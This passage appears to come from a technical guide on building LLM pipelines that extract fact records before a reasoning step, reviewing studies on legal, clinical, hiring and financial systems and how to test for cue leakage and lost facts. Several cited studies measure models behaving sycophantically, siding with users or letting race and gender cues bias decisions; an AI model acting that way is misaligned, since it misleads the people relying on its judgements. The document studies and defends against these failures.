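A solver is most useful when many rules interact, as they do in criminal law. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4M, a system for Chinese criminal cases. Two language models read the same case separately, one instructed to maximise the chance of conviction and the other the chance of acquittal. Each lists facts and the articles of law it identifies as relevant. Another model translates both lists into logical statements, and the solver Z3 checks them against the law.

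In one real case, a man had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution model recorded his earlier drug convictions, and the defence model recorded his full confession and the small quantity. Z3 then tried the sentencing rules, starting with the most severe. The quantity was too small for the first two, and the record contained no serious circumstance that would trigger the third, so Z3 returned a sentence of up to three years. A final "judge" model chose two years, while the actual court had given him 14 months. The solver limited the range, but language models determined what counted as a serious circumstance and where in the range the sentence should fall.

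If the statements contradict each other, Z3 identifies the smallest conflicting set and the extractors revise it, up to three times before people can step in. This doesn't catch omissions, because a record without the confession is still consistent. Using opposed extractors offers some protection against omissions, since each is likely to look for facts that the other might miss. A triage service could do the same by having one extractor look for reasons to hurry and another for reasons to wait. The first would be more likely to record the man's blood thinner, and the second might well record the daughter's heartburn theory.

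The results are mixed. L4M scored an F1 of 75% at identifying the articles for specific offences, compared with 70% for GPT-4o alone. Its sentence lengths were off by 17.3 months on average, but Claude 4 Sonnet alone was off by only 16.0. Removing the defence model raised L4M's error to 20.0 months. Removing the solver apparently raised it to 25.3, but all three scores reported for that version are identical to those of GPT-4o with retrieved statutes, which also lacks the two extractors, so they probably do not isolate the solver's effect. When a change in the facts made new articles applicable, L4M found 56.3% of them and DeepSeek V3 alone found 55.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes in extraction. L4M also assumes that each provision has one definite meaning, so it cannot represent terms that legislators deliberately left open.

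The same team's later system, LexGuard, gives better evidence that the solver helps. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 79% on specific offences with the solver and 61% without it. GPT-5.2 alone scored 70%, so here too, dividing up the work without a formal final step lowered the score. The team also added material that should not affect the outcome, such as irrelevant expert opinions and emotional framing. LexGuard kept its prediction unchanged in 26% of these cases, against 6% for GPT-5.2 alone. The test was severe, because the additions included deliberate attacks. A solver cannot be swayed by an expert's opinion, so the additions must have influenced LexGuard through the language models around the solver.

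### A threshold can shift with the amount of evidence

A fixed rule can also go wrong when it combines facts from several documents. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads each source separately and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and the place it came from. The categories depend on observable features, such as the length of the source, because models' stated confidence is unreliable. Code then adds up the weights of the sources that support a conclusion and accepts the conclusion if the total reaches a threshold.

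Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a claimant had a back injury before taking out a policy, and accepts that he did if two doctors' letters mention one. This rule gives the same answer whether there are three letters or six. But if each doctor would normally have mentioned an injury, the four out of six letters that don't mention one are strong evidence against it.

Let *n* be the number of letters and *k* the number that mention the injury. Let α be the probability that the model finds a mention if the claimant had the injury, and β the probability if he did not. If the letters are independent given the truth, then

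log-odds of injury = prior log-odds + *k* log(α/β) + (*n* − *k*) log((1 − α)/(1 − β))

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In Wu's numerical example, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the prior probability is 20%. Each mention adds 1.50 to the log-odds and each silence subtracts 2.08. The probability of an injury is 39% with three letters and about 0.1% with six, yet the rule accepts both, so its real standard of proof falls as the insurer gathers more letters. Wu calls this *count-scale drift* and proposes applying the threshold to the log-odds instead of the count.

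This result is mathematical, and the failure has not been measured. Wu's deployed system still adds up weights, the evaluation of its reading step used only 33 cases, and no experiment compared ways of combining the evidence. The drift also disappears if a source's silence is not evidence either way. A letter about a broken wrist would probably not mention the claimant's back, so counting its silence as evidence against a back injury would create a new error. When sources are few, similar and undisputed, Wu recommends putting them all in one prompt.

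### How much of the source text to give back

The developer also has to decide whether to give the reasoner access to the source text. The table shows how each choice would affect the case of the man with chest tightness if the extractor had missed his blood thinner.

| Access | The blood thinner | The daughter's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lost, unless someone asks him | Kept out, unless the extractor let it into the record |
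| Quotations for the recorded facts | Still lost | Returns only if a quoted sentence contains it |
| Passages on request | Recovered if the reasoner asks about medicines | Returns if a requested passage contains it |
| Full text | Available | Always present |

Quotations restore wording that the extractor dropped, such as "probably", but not facts that have no entry. A search of the source text can recover those facts. If the reasoner searches for anything about medicines, the program can return the sentence about the blood thinner. The reasoner would also need the preceding sentence for the date, but a window one sentence wider would include the daughter's sentence too. A search for anything that might explain his symptoms would return her theory directly.

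The search also works only if the reasoner requests the right information. The program could instead ask about medicines for every patient. It could also send each question to the extractor, which would reread the message and return a new entry, giving the reasoner the fact without the passage. This requires another call, and the extractor may repeat its mistake, but it is less likely to dismiss the blood thinner as background when the question is about medicines.

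Giving the reasoning stage the full source text restores every detail that extraction dropped, but it can remove most of the protection against misleading details, as it did in Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia test. It made little difference on Struppek and colleagues' mathematics problems, which contained no opinions to reintroduce.

Giving the reasoning stage the full source text can still be the better choice when extraction is the less reliable step. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested systems that calculate clinical risk scores from emergency notes. On untidy notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99.8% accuracy when it read the notes directly and could ask questions, while a pipeline with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its extractor reached 98.6%. The difference may be due more to the models than to their access to the notes.

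With a fixed rule, the restriction has to apply before the rule runs. The code in ALLMTS receives only yes-or-no answers, but the model gives each answer after reading the whole intake note, so an opinion in the note could affect any of them. An opinion can influence the answer less when the question is whether the pain has lasted more than five minutes than when it is whether the patient seems seriously ill.

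### Unknown is not absent

The reasoner has to preserve the form's distinction between symptoms a patient denies and symptoms the patient does not mention. As *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out, a patient may have left a symptom out only because nobody asked about it.

Recording a missing fact as "unknown" helps only if the reasoner handles it differently from "no". ALLMTS treats anything missing from the note as a "no", and its developers are working on a version with an "unknown" answer. Pellet does not treat a missing assertion as false, but Sadowski and Chudziak's rules apply only if every condition is present, so an unknown condition blocks the conclusion just as a false one would.

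Asking the model for each condition and its opposite is a poor way to record the difference. When Sadowski and Chudziak tried this, average F1 fell by 5 points. A single field with three possible values is probably easier for the extractor.

Vera Zúñiga's pipeline uses such fields. The extractor marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation for anything it reports finding. Code then calculates every score that is still possible. On the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. Suppose a patient has 2 points and the only unknown is troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 more. The total could be from 2 to 4, which spans two categories, so the program prompts for the result. If the patient has 0 points, even the worst result leaves the risk low, so the program does not prompt for it.

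On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated clinician to answer questions, this method chose the correct risk category 99.4% of the time. Asking for every missing input was equally accurate but took almost twice as many questions, 1.78 per case instead of 0.92. Treating missing inputs as normal cut accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Vera Zúñiga designed the cases so that half of the notes did not determine the category, which affects the 8.5% figure, but that share may be close to what happens in practice. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts determined the category only 52% of the time, and 13% of the time for HEART.

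The method also makes some extraction errors less dangerous. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 17% of the findings that notes explicitly ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the program could ask about them. The program would not have asked about an undocumented symptom that the model had marked as absent.

### When to ask and when to decline

For the man with chest tightness and sweating, a missing entry for blood thinners should not delay the ambulance, and the service can ask about medicines while the ambulance is on its way. If he had only a mild ache, the decision could depend on whether he takes blood thinners, so the service should ask before it tells him to wait.

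Language models may not be reliable at deciding when to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT on 200 sets of clinical evidence. For each set, the models chose whether to make a decision, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. The three disagreed in 137 of the 200 cases. When the reasoner is a language model, the program can help decide whether to ask about a missing fact by running the record twice, once with the fact marked as present and once as absent. If the answers differ by more than they do when the model rereads the same record, the fact is worth asking about. With many missing facts, there are soon too many combinations to test, and a clinician has to choose which ones to run.

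Vera Zúñiga also simulated a clinician who could not answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% incorrectly. The pipeline's accuracy fell to 87.0%, mostly because it declined to choose a category, which counted as an error. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy when working directly from the notes fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases.

When the program cannot decline, it can choose the most serious category that the facts still allow. With the less reliable clinician, this put 0.3% of patients in a category that was too low and roughly 10% to 13% in one that was too high, which is a reasonable trade for chest pain. A lender has no equally safe default, because refusing a sound applicant and lending to someone who cannot repay both do harm. An undecided application should therefore go to a person.

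### What a cited fact can show

A reviewer can trace a fixed rule's answer exactly. ALLMTS returns the question that produced the recommendation along with every other answer in the guideline, and anyone can repeat the last step by hand. A language model's citations are less reliable evidence because the model generates them as part of its answer and may cite one fact when something else in the record influenced it. Deleting the cited fact and rerunning the reasoner will show whether the answer depends on that fact.

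Neither kind of trace shows that the record is complete. Every citation of the man's three-line record was correct, but the record omitted his blood thinner. An entry reading "blood thinner: not stated" could prompt a nurse to ask about it, but the form would include that entry only if its designer had expected blood thinners to matter.

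## Check whether misleading cues survive extraction

A fact record can leave out the daughter's opinion and still be influenced by it, because the extractor read her words before writing the record. This surviving influence of a misleading cue is called *leakage*. Removing a cue can work, but most of the direct evidence comes from one study of an old model.

### System 2 Attention

Weston and Sukhbaatar named their rewriting method System 2 Attention, after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. They prompted LLaMA-2-70B-chat to "extract the part that is unbiased and not their opinion" from a user's text, and to write the context and the question separately.

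The trivia test had 200 questions. The model answered 82% correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion. When the prompt included an opinion and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way, the model scored 92% if the user had suggested the right answer and 38% if the user had suggested a wrong one. After the prompt was rewritten, the model scored about the same as it had without an opinion, though slightly lower when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Rewriting therefore removed helpful hints as well as harmful ones.

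In one variant, some trace of the user's suggestion probably survived the rewriting. The standard method repeated the instruction to be unbiased in the second call. Without that instruction, the answers again leaned towards the user's suggestion when it was correct, even though the second call contained only the rewritten text.

For arithmetic, Weston and Sukhbaatar used GSM-IC, a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, from Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). One problem is to find how much candy Mary has, and it includes the irrelevant fact that Max has 1,000 more books than she does. LLaMA put the 1,000 into its equation and answered 328 instead of 25. A rewriting prompt for "related and useful" text raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem,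 and by about 12 points when it was random. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy, although Shi and colleagues had reported that it helped.

The last task was to comment on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. GPT-4 rated the comments for neutrality, with 5 as the most neutral. They scored 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting, with nearly the same overall quality. Scoring higher after rewriting than without the remark is not clearly a success, because Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that rewriting also toned down the argument itself, and because neutral comments score well even when an argument is bad and deserves criticism.

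### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) compares original, summarised and filtered context, but in a system where the model debates its own answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues built a more controlled successor to GSM-IC in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) and found that irrelevant material still affected the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. They improved the models' resistance by training them on strong distractors, not by removing the distractors.

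*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, by Christian and Mazor (2026), reports the closest recent test of removal. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a blind version of each decision that left out both attributes. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds of "yes", between a model's answer to a prompt and its answer to the blind version.

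| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original and a redacted copy in one conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Putting a redacted copy beside the original did the same. These distances do not measure how many decisions changed, since a confident "yes" can remain a "yes" even after a large shift in log-odds.

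A model that receives only the redacted text, in a separate call, answers without seeing the removed details. When Christian and Mazor showed both models this blind answer before asking them to decide, the models mostly followed it and came closer to it than with any other remedy. But they did not follow it impartially. In 60 disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A pipeline should therefore return the reasoner's answer without letting a model that has read the original message revise it.

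In those tests, the researchers redacted the text. When the models redacted it themselves, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in gendered pronouns 18% or 33% of the time, depending on the instruction. Qwen left them in 65% or 78% of the time. An extractor can also leave in pronouns that reveal a person's gender, even when it omits explicit mentions of it.

A better prompt may be enough for some models. *SWAY* (2026) tested a prompt that has the model consider a claim as both true and false before answering. When users expressed their view strongly, the prompt cut Claude Opus's score for siding with them from 1.40 to 0.02, where zero means siding neither with nor against them. Claude Haiku already tended to side against users, and the prompt strengthened that tendency.

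### Three routes into the record

The extractor can select facts that fit the misleading cue. If the daughter's heartburn theory partly influences the selection, the extractor may keep the man's chest tightness but omit his sweating and his blood thinner, neither of which suggests heartburn. The facts it keeps would all be true and would pass a quotation check.

The extractor can also keep the right facts but word them to match the cue. The man wrote that his chest "has felt tight for two hours". If the input also includes "he always worries", the extractor might write "mild chest discomfort", and nothing in the extracted text would show the reasoner that he never called it mild.

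Finally, the extractor can remove an attribute but keep details correlated with it. Suppose the man had also written that he is homeless, and the clinic does not want this to affect how urgently it sees him. The extractor leaves it out but records that he has no regular doctor and keeps his tablets in his coat. A clinician might want both facts, but a model could infer from them that he is homeless.

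### Nursing notes show all three

Nurses who write notes about a patient do something similar to extraction, and they know the patient's race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from the notes of about 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained classifiers to tell Black patients from White ones. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

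Some of the words that predicted race were medical facts correlated with it, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others suggest that staff were selective in what they recorded. Mentions of reddened or bruised skin predicted that a patient was White, possibly because staff overlook these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Wording also differed, with nurses somewhat more often describing Black patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding". Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73, so banning a list of words would not have been enough to hide patients' race.

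Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the redacted notes. The researchers chose four notes that their model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two on which it was undecided. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The model did no better on those ten notes, which weakens the comparison behind the researchers' conclusion that people cannot detect what the classifiers detect. Still, the physicians' guesses suggest that a reviewer should not expect to notice such traces by reading single records.

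To test whether the traces could do harm, Adam and colleagues paired the notes with invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients, and trained a model on them. A 10-point gap in the training decisions led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points. These sizes do not carry over to a language model used as a reasoner, because it has not learned from one clinic's decisions.

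### Redacted résumés

The best evidence that a model's wording can reveal a cue comes from German résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names and changing nothing else. They then deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form and trained a classifier to guess whether the name had been male or female. Its AUC was 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. Classifiers could barely tell whether the name had been German or Turkish, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 for the same models.

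Much of the signal came from which German word the models used for a specialist. They tended to write *Fachkraft*, which is gender-neutral, for women and *Fachmann* for men. The clean-up program merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* unchanged, so the difference survived. A form with a fixed list of job titles would have removed this particular difference, as would deleting the name before the model wrote anything. Leininger and colleagues had also told the models to fill gaps in the profiles with realistic assumptions, which gave them more freedom than an extractor should have.

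In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men and women from four ethnic groups in Singapore. Language models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, but it needed the other details to infer gender. Its F1 for gender rose from 47% with only languages to 77% with activities added and 98% with all the added details.

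Deleting languages does not necessarily hide ethnicity, since other details, such as volunteering at a mosque, would still be informative about it. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they showed that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity but did not test whether other details reveal it once languages are gone.

The added details also affected hiring decisions. When models chose between each résumé and the same one without the details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 points, averaged over 18 models. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men usually did best. Asking the models to explain their decisions before making them widened the average gap slightly, to 7.2 points. Some of the details may be relevant to a job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But in a smaller test where the résumés differed only in the stated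 language, which no job required, all four models favoured the Chinese version most often. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps measure how susceptible the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

It is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to a detail itself or to an attribute it infers from that detail. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using two historically Black colleges and two mainly White ones. A college also signals prestige and region, so race was not the only possible cause of the bias. But suppressing the models' internal representation of race, which the researchers had located with separate data, significantly reduced the bias. This suggests that inferred race was at least part of the cause.

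### The four-cell test

To measure how much of a cue's influence survives extraction, the developer needs the reasoner's decisions from both the source text and the fact record, each with and without the cue. The developer can reuse the paired texts from the narrative test, with their neutral remarks, and the extractor processes each version separately. The reasoner and the question stay the same throughout.

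Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 borderline messages through all four conditions, and the cue is a relative's unfounded reassurance. These invented results are the shares of patients whom the reasoner tells to come in tonight:

| | Without the reassurance | With the reassurance | Effect of the reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 60% | 42% | −18 points |
| Fact record | 57% | 52% | −5 points |

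The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects:

(52 − 57) − (42 − 60) = 13 points

Extraction has removed 13 of the 18 points, or 72% of the cue's influence, and the other 5 points are leakage. An interaction of zero would mean extraction did not reduce the cue's influence.

Leaving out a condition can mislead. If the clinic compared only the two conditions with the reassurance, it would find a 10-point difference and underestimate the protection. If it compared the clean source text with the record from the reassuring version, it would attribute an 8-point drop to leakage. Extraction itself causes 3 of those points, because it lowers the share from 60% to 57% even when there is no reassurance to remove.

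Weston and Sukhbaatar did not report accuracy on clean trivia questions that the model had rewritten. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower on rewritten questions that had included an opinion than on clean questions left unchanged. Without the missing measurement, that difference could be due to the opinion leaking through, damage from rewriting, or chance.

Small tests are not much use here because the interaction combines the random error of four measurements. With 1,000 independent messages in each cell, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points on the 13-point interaction and about 4.4 points on the 5-point leakage, so the clinic could only just distinguish the leakage from zero. With 200 messages per cell, the margin on the interaction would be nearly 14 points. Using the same messages in all four cells usually narrows these margins.

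An extractor that always returned a blank record would show no leakage, because the reasoner would treat every patient alike. The test therefore also needs the changed-fact versions, to confirm that decisions from the record still respond when a symptom changes. The clinic should count flips in individual cases, as in the narrative test. Rereading noise is higher for the pipeline because both the extractor and the reasoner vary between runs, so the clinic should measure it by repeating both steps on the same clean message.

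Checking a sample of the reasoner's explanations, as well as its decisions, may reveal a cue that has not yet changed an answer. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the gender and ethnicity of patients in published clinical cases and found that a model could choose the right answer through biased reasoning.

### Compare the records

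The four-cell test measures leakage but doesn't show where it occurs, so the developer can compare the two records from each pair of texts, field by field. If "sweating" appears in 97% of the records from clean messages and 88% of those from messages with the reassurance, the extractor is selecting facts to fit the cue. If the severity field changes from "not mentioned" to "mild", the cue is affecting the extractor's wording.

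Records also differ by chance, so the developer should extract twice from each clean message and count how often the two records disagree. A program can compare records that use a fixed form. If the records are free text, a person has to judge whether "tight" and "uncomfortable" mean the same thing, and that person should not know which version of the message each record came from.

The result suggests using required fields, which make it harder to drop a symptom unnoticed, and a fixed set of values, which limits rewording. Alternatively, the model could list only the sentences to remove, and ordinary code could delete them. Weston and Sukhbaatar mention something similar as a way to save computation. It would also prevent the model from rewording the remaining text, though the model could still choose the wrong sentences to remove.

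### Train a classifier to find the cue

A classifier can detect patterns too faint to see in any single pair. The developer collects records from both versions of several hundred messages, labels each record by whether its source text contained the cue, and trains the classifier to predict the label. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out records means the classifier found no trace of the cue.

Leininger and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They kept all résumés from one profile together, in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising a profile. They used a simple classifier, logistic regression on word frequencies, with a penalty that discards unhelpful words. The few words left show where the leak is. They repeated the split 30 times and gave most weight to words that kept reappearing, such as *Fachkraft*.

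If a simple classifier finds no misleading cues in the extracted records, that is weak evidence that they are gone, because it cannot detect meaning that depends on word order. The developer should also try a stronger classifier, perhaps a language model. The records must come from matched pairs. In ordinary messages, patients whose relatives reassure them may really have milder symptoms, so a classifier could predict the reassurance from legitimate facts about the symptoms.

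### When the tests disagree

A record can fail the classifier test and pass the four-cell test. For example, the extractor might write "tightness in chest" after reading the reassurance and "chest tightness" otherwise. A classifier would detect the cue every time, but the reasoner would probably treat the two phrases alike. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover an attribute does not prove that decisions are biased. The difference in wording is still worth removing if that is easy, because a different reasoner might respond to it.

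The opposite can happen when the cue causes scattered omissions. If the extractor drops sweating from one record, a blood thinner from another and fainting from a third, no single word marks the affected records, and a simple classifier may find nothing. But each omission can change a decision, so the four-cell test would detect the effect. Comparing the records would show which facts were missing.

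If the two records in each pair are identical and decisions still differ by more than noise, the cue is reaching the model outside the record. The program may have linked the two calls, or copied the user's question, which could contain the opinion.

Tests that only add or remove an explicit cue can miss correlated details. If the developer deletes "I am homeless" from one version of a message but leaves the coat and the missing doctor in both, the reasoner can infer homelessness either way. The records and decisions will match, and the classifier will find nothing. To detect this problem, the developer has to vary the correlated details as well, as Tan and colleagues did, or train the classifier to predict housing status from the records of real patients whose status the clinic knows. If the classifier can predict it, a clinician has to decide which of the revealing details the reasoner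 needs.

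## Measure what extraction lost and restore it

A record that passes every leakage test may still lack facts that the reasoner needs. The most detailed measurements of how lost facts change decisions come from finance, where language models condense company reports and another model or a person acts on the condensed versions.

### Decisions from filings and from 20 bullet points

For *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected documents from the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. (A different team built NoisyBench.) The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. Language models condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

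Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. They read either the source text or the bullet points and estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% (bear), gain more than 5% (bull) or end up in between (neutral) over the next quarter. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and treated the most probable outcome as the decision.

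A *decision flip* is a case whose decision changes when the record replaces the source text. *Total variation distance* (TVD) also captures smaller shifts. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TVD = ½ Σ<sub>*v*</sub> |*p*<sub>record</sub>(*v*) − *p*<sub>source</sub>(*v*)|

These two companies are inventions:

| | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, source text | 20% | 45% | 35% | Neutral |
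| Company A, record | 10% | 35% | 55% | Bull |
| Company B, source text | 10% | 20% | 70% | Bull |
| Company B, record | 20% | 30% | 50% | Bull |

For both companies, the probabilities change by 10, 10 and 20 points, so the TVD is 0.20. Only company A's decision flips, because it was closer to a boundary. A flip rate alone would not capture the change in company B's probabilities.

### How much of the change is noise

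When GPT-5.4 mini was simply told to select the 20 most important facts, the decision models changed 31.5% of their decisions on filings and 24.9% on calls after reading its records. They changed only 7.0% and 5.7% when they reread the source text, so rereading noise explains only part of the effect. The records also shifted the models' estimates for filings well beyond this noise, with an average TVD of 0.153, compared with 0.050 for rereading.

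The noise differs between models. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies a noise rate on filings of about 3% for one decision model and 11% for the other. Noise also depends on how many readings are averaged. Two single readings of the same filing disagreed 9.8% of the time, and averaging three readings presumably lowered the rate to 7.0%. If the finished system will read each record once, the developer should compare single readings. The flip rate also changes with the number of possible answers. When Gemini chose among five ranges of return instead of three, the same simple records flipped 36.0% of its decisions on filings, up from 33.0%.

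On a subset of 150 documents, the researchers varied the limit on record length from 5 to 40 bullet points. Longer records brought the probabilities closer to those from the source text, but the flip rate stayed well above the noise. The researchers also compared four extractors. Records from two different extractors led to the same decision about 75% of the time on average, and some extractors tended to make the outlook seem worse while others tended to make it seem better.

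### Missing qualifiers

A record that says "Revenue rose 8%" is misleading if it omits that managers had forecast 12%. To check whether the records were losing this kind of information, Lee and colleagues had a model split each filing into single facts and sort them into three groups. *Headline* facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. *Context* facts affect how to read a headline, for instance by adding a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting development. They correspond to the qualifiers on the extraction form. The remaining facts are *boilerplate*.

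Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the simple records. Records of the earnings calls, which were shorter, kept most of the context.

The researchers then added some of the omitted facts back to the records that had flipped a decision. Adding context restored the original decision in 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%, perhaps because some decisions were so close that almost any change could reverse them. For the calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19% to 27% with other facts.

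Missing qualifiers therefore seem to cause some of the flips, but the test has weaknesses. The model that sorted the facts was told to label a fact as context if removing it would change how a decision model read a headline. This selected for facts that were likely to matter, so their advantage over boilerplate is unsurprising. The researchers report no comparison with omitted headline facts, which might have restored just as many decisions. Even with the context restored, 63% of the flipped filings did not recover.

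The simple prompt probably contributed to the problem. It required exactly one fact per bullet point, so a growth figure and the forecast it missed would take up two of the 20 places. A developer who asks for a numbered list of single facts may encourage the same loss.

### Ask for qualifiers, or audit several records

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies while keeping the limit of 20 bullet points. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped, averaged over the two decision models.

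| What the decision model read | Filings | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Source text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Simple record | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Merger of simple records from two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Record from a prompt that asks for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Better of two such records, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The prompt for qualifiers instructs the extractor to keep each number with the context needed to interpret it, such as last year's figure or the company's forecast, and to include caveats that would change the interpretation. This clearly reduced flips for filings, but the improvement for calls was small enough to be due to chance.

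For the audit, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote a record using that prompt. A model acting as auditor looked for differences between the two records, searched the source text for the relevant words and read short passages around them. It had to make at least four such checks. It then chose the record that overstated the source less or, if they tied, the one with better coverage. The auditor could not edit the record, because in early trials its edits tended to separate facts from their context.

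One audit compared two records covering Lockheed Martin's prospects from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system. Managers had said on an earnings call that they could not yet quantify the opportunity. One record listed Golden Dome and munitions as "the main new upside". The auditor chose the other, which kept the managers' caveat and their warning about possible further losses on older programmes. Gemini's decision was neutral when it was given either the source text or the chosen record, but bullish when it was given the rejected one.

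Auditing cost $9.07 for the filings, compared with $8.06 for asking for qualifiers and $6.69 for the simple prompt. For both kinds of document, its advantage over asking for qualifiers could have been due to chance. A developer should therefore start with the prompt that asks for qualifiers and add an audit only if tests on their own texts justify it. With either method, about a fifth of the decisions still flipped.

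That prompt requires the extractor's bullet points to lead to the same investment judgement as the full source. This requirement is unsuitable for a pipeline that has to remove misleading cues. If the daughter's heartburn theory would have led a model to tell the man to wait, an extractor under a similar requirement would have to write a record that leads to the same advice. A clinic can use the prompt's request for comparisons and caveats but leave out the requirement to preserve the judgement.

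### A flip can be an improvement

Lee and colleagues measured how far decisions departed from a model's reading of the source text, and that reading may be wrong. When a misleading cue has swayed the model, a successful extractor should flip the decision. The developer cannot tell from the flip rate alone whether the extractor lost evidence or removed bias, and so also needs correct answers from people who know the field.

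Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 messages correctly when it reads the source texts, and that switching to fact records flips 100 of its decisions. Of these, 55 go from wrong to right, 35 from right to wrong, and 10 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Counting all 100 flips as damage would overstate the harm, but looking only at the two-point gain would miss the 35 patients who now receive wrong advice instead of correct advice. Those 35 cases are the ones to examine for lost facts. It helps to count separately those whose messages contain no misleading cue, because removing a cue cannot explain the change in those cases.

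A test in a commercial share-forecasting product suggests that some departures from the source text are improvements. Lee and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the product's predictions and the shares' later returns. Records chosen by audit raised this correlation by 8.3% over the source texts and by 23.8% over simple records, which implies that simple records did about 12.5% worse than the source texts. The researchers report only relative changes, for about 100 companies over three quarters, so it is uncertain whether the gain over the source texts would last. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the model's first reading as the truth.

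### Use reference facts to locate the error

Comparing decisions with the correct answers shows which ones were wrong, but not whether the extractor or the reasoner caused the error. To find out, the developer can have people write or check a fact record for each test case. These *reference facts* should use the same form as the extracted record. The developer then runs the reasoner separately on the source text, the extracted record and the reference facts.

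If accuracy is higher with the reference facts than with the extracted record, the extractor has lost or distorted something. Any errors that remain with the reference facts come from the reasoner, or from a form that has no place for the fact that decides the answer. A second set of reference facts, written without the form, can distinguish these two causes. The people who write the facts should not know the correct answer, because they might otherwise emphasise whatever supports it.

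Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) made this comparison with simulated data in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*. They generated 30 days in the lives of 480 imaginary people and described each life through five sources: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an activity log and a device log. The sources conflicted in realistic ways. For example, planners overstated what people would do, and self-reports exaggerated exercise. GPT-5.4 extracted what each source implied about 18 questions on topics such as sleep, work and diet. The simulation had produced the sources from structured data, so the researchers could also read each source's answer directly from those data and use these answers as the reference facts.

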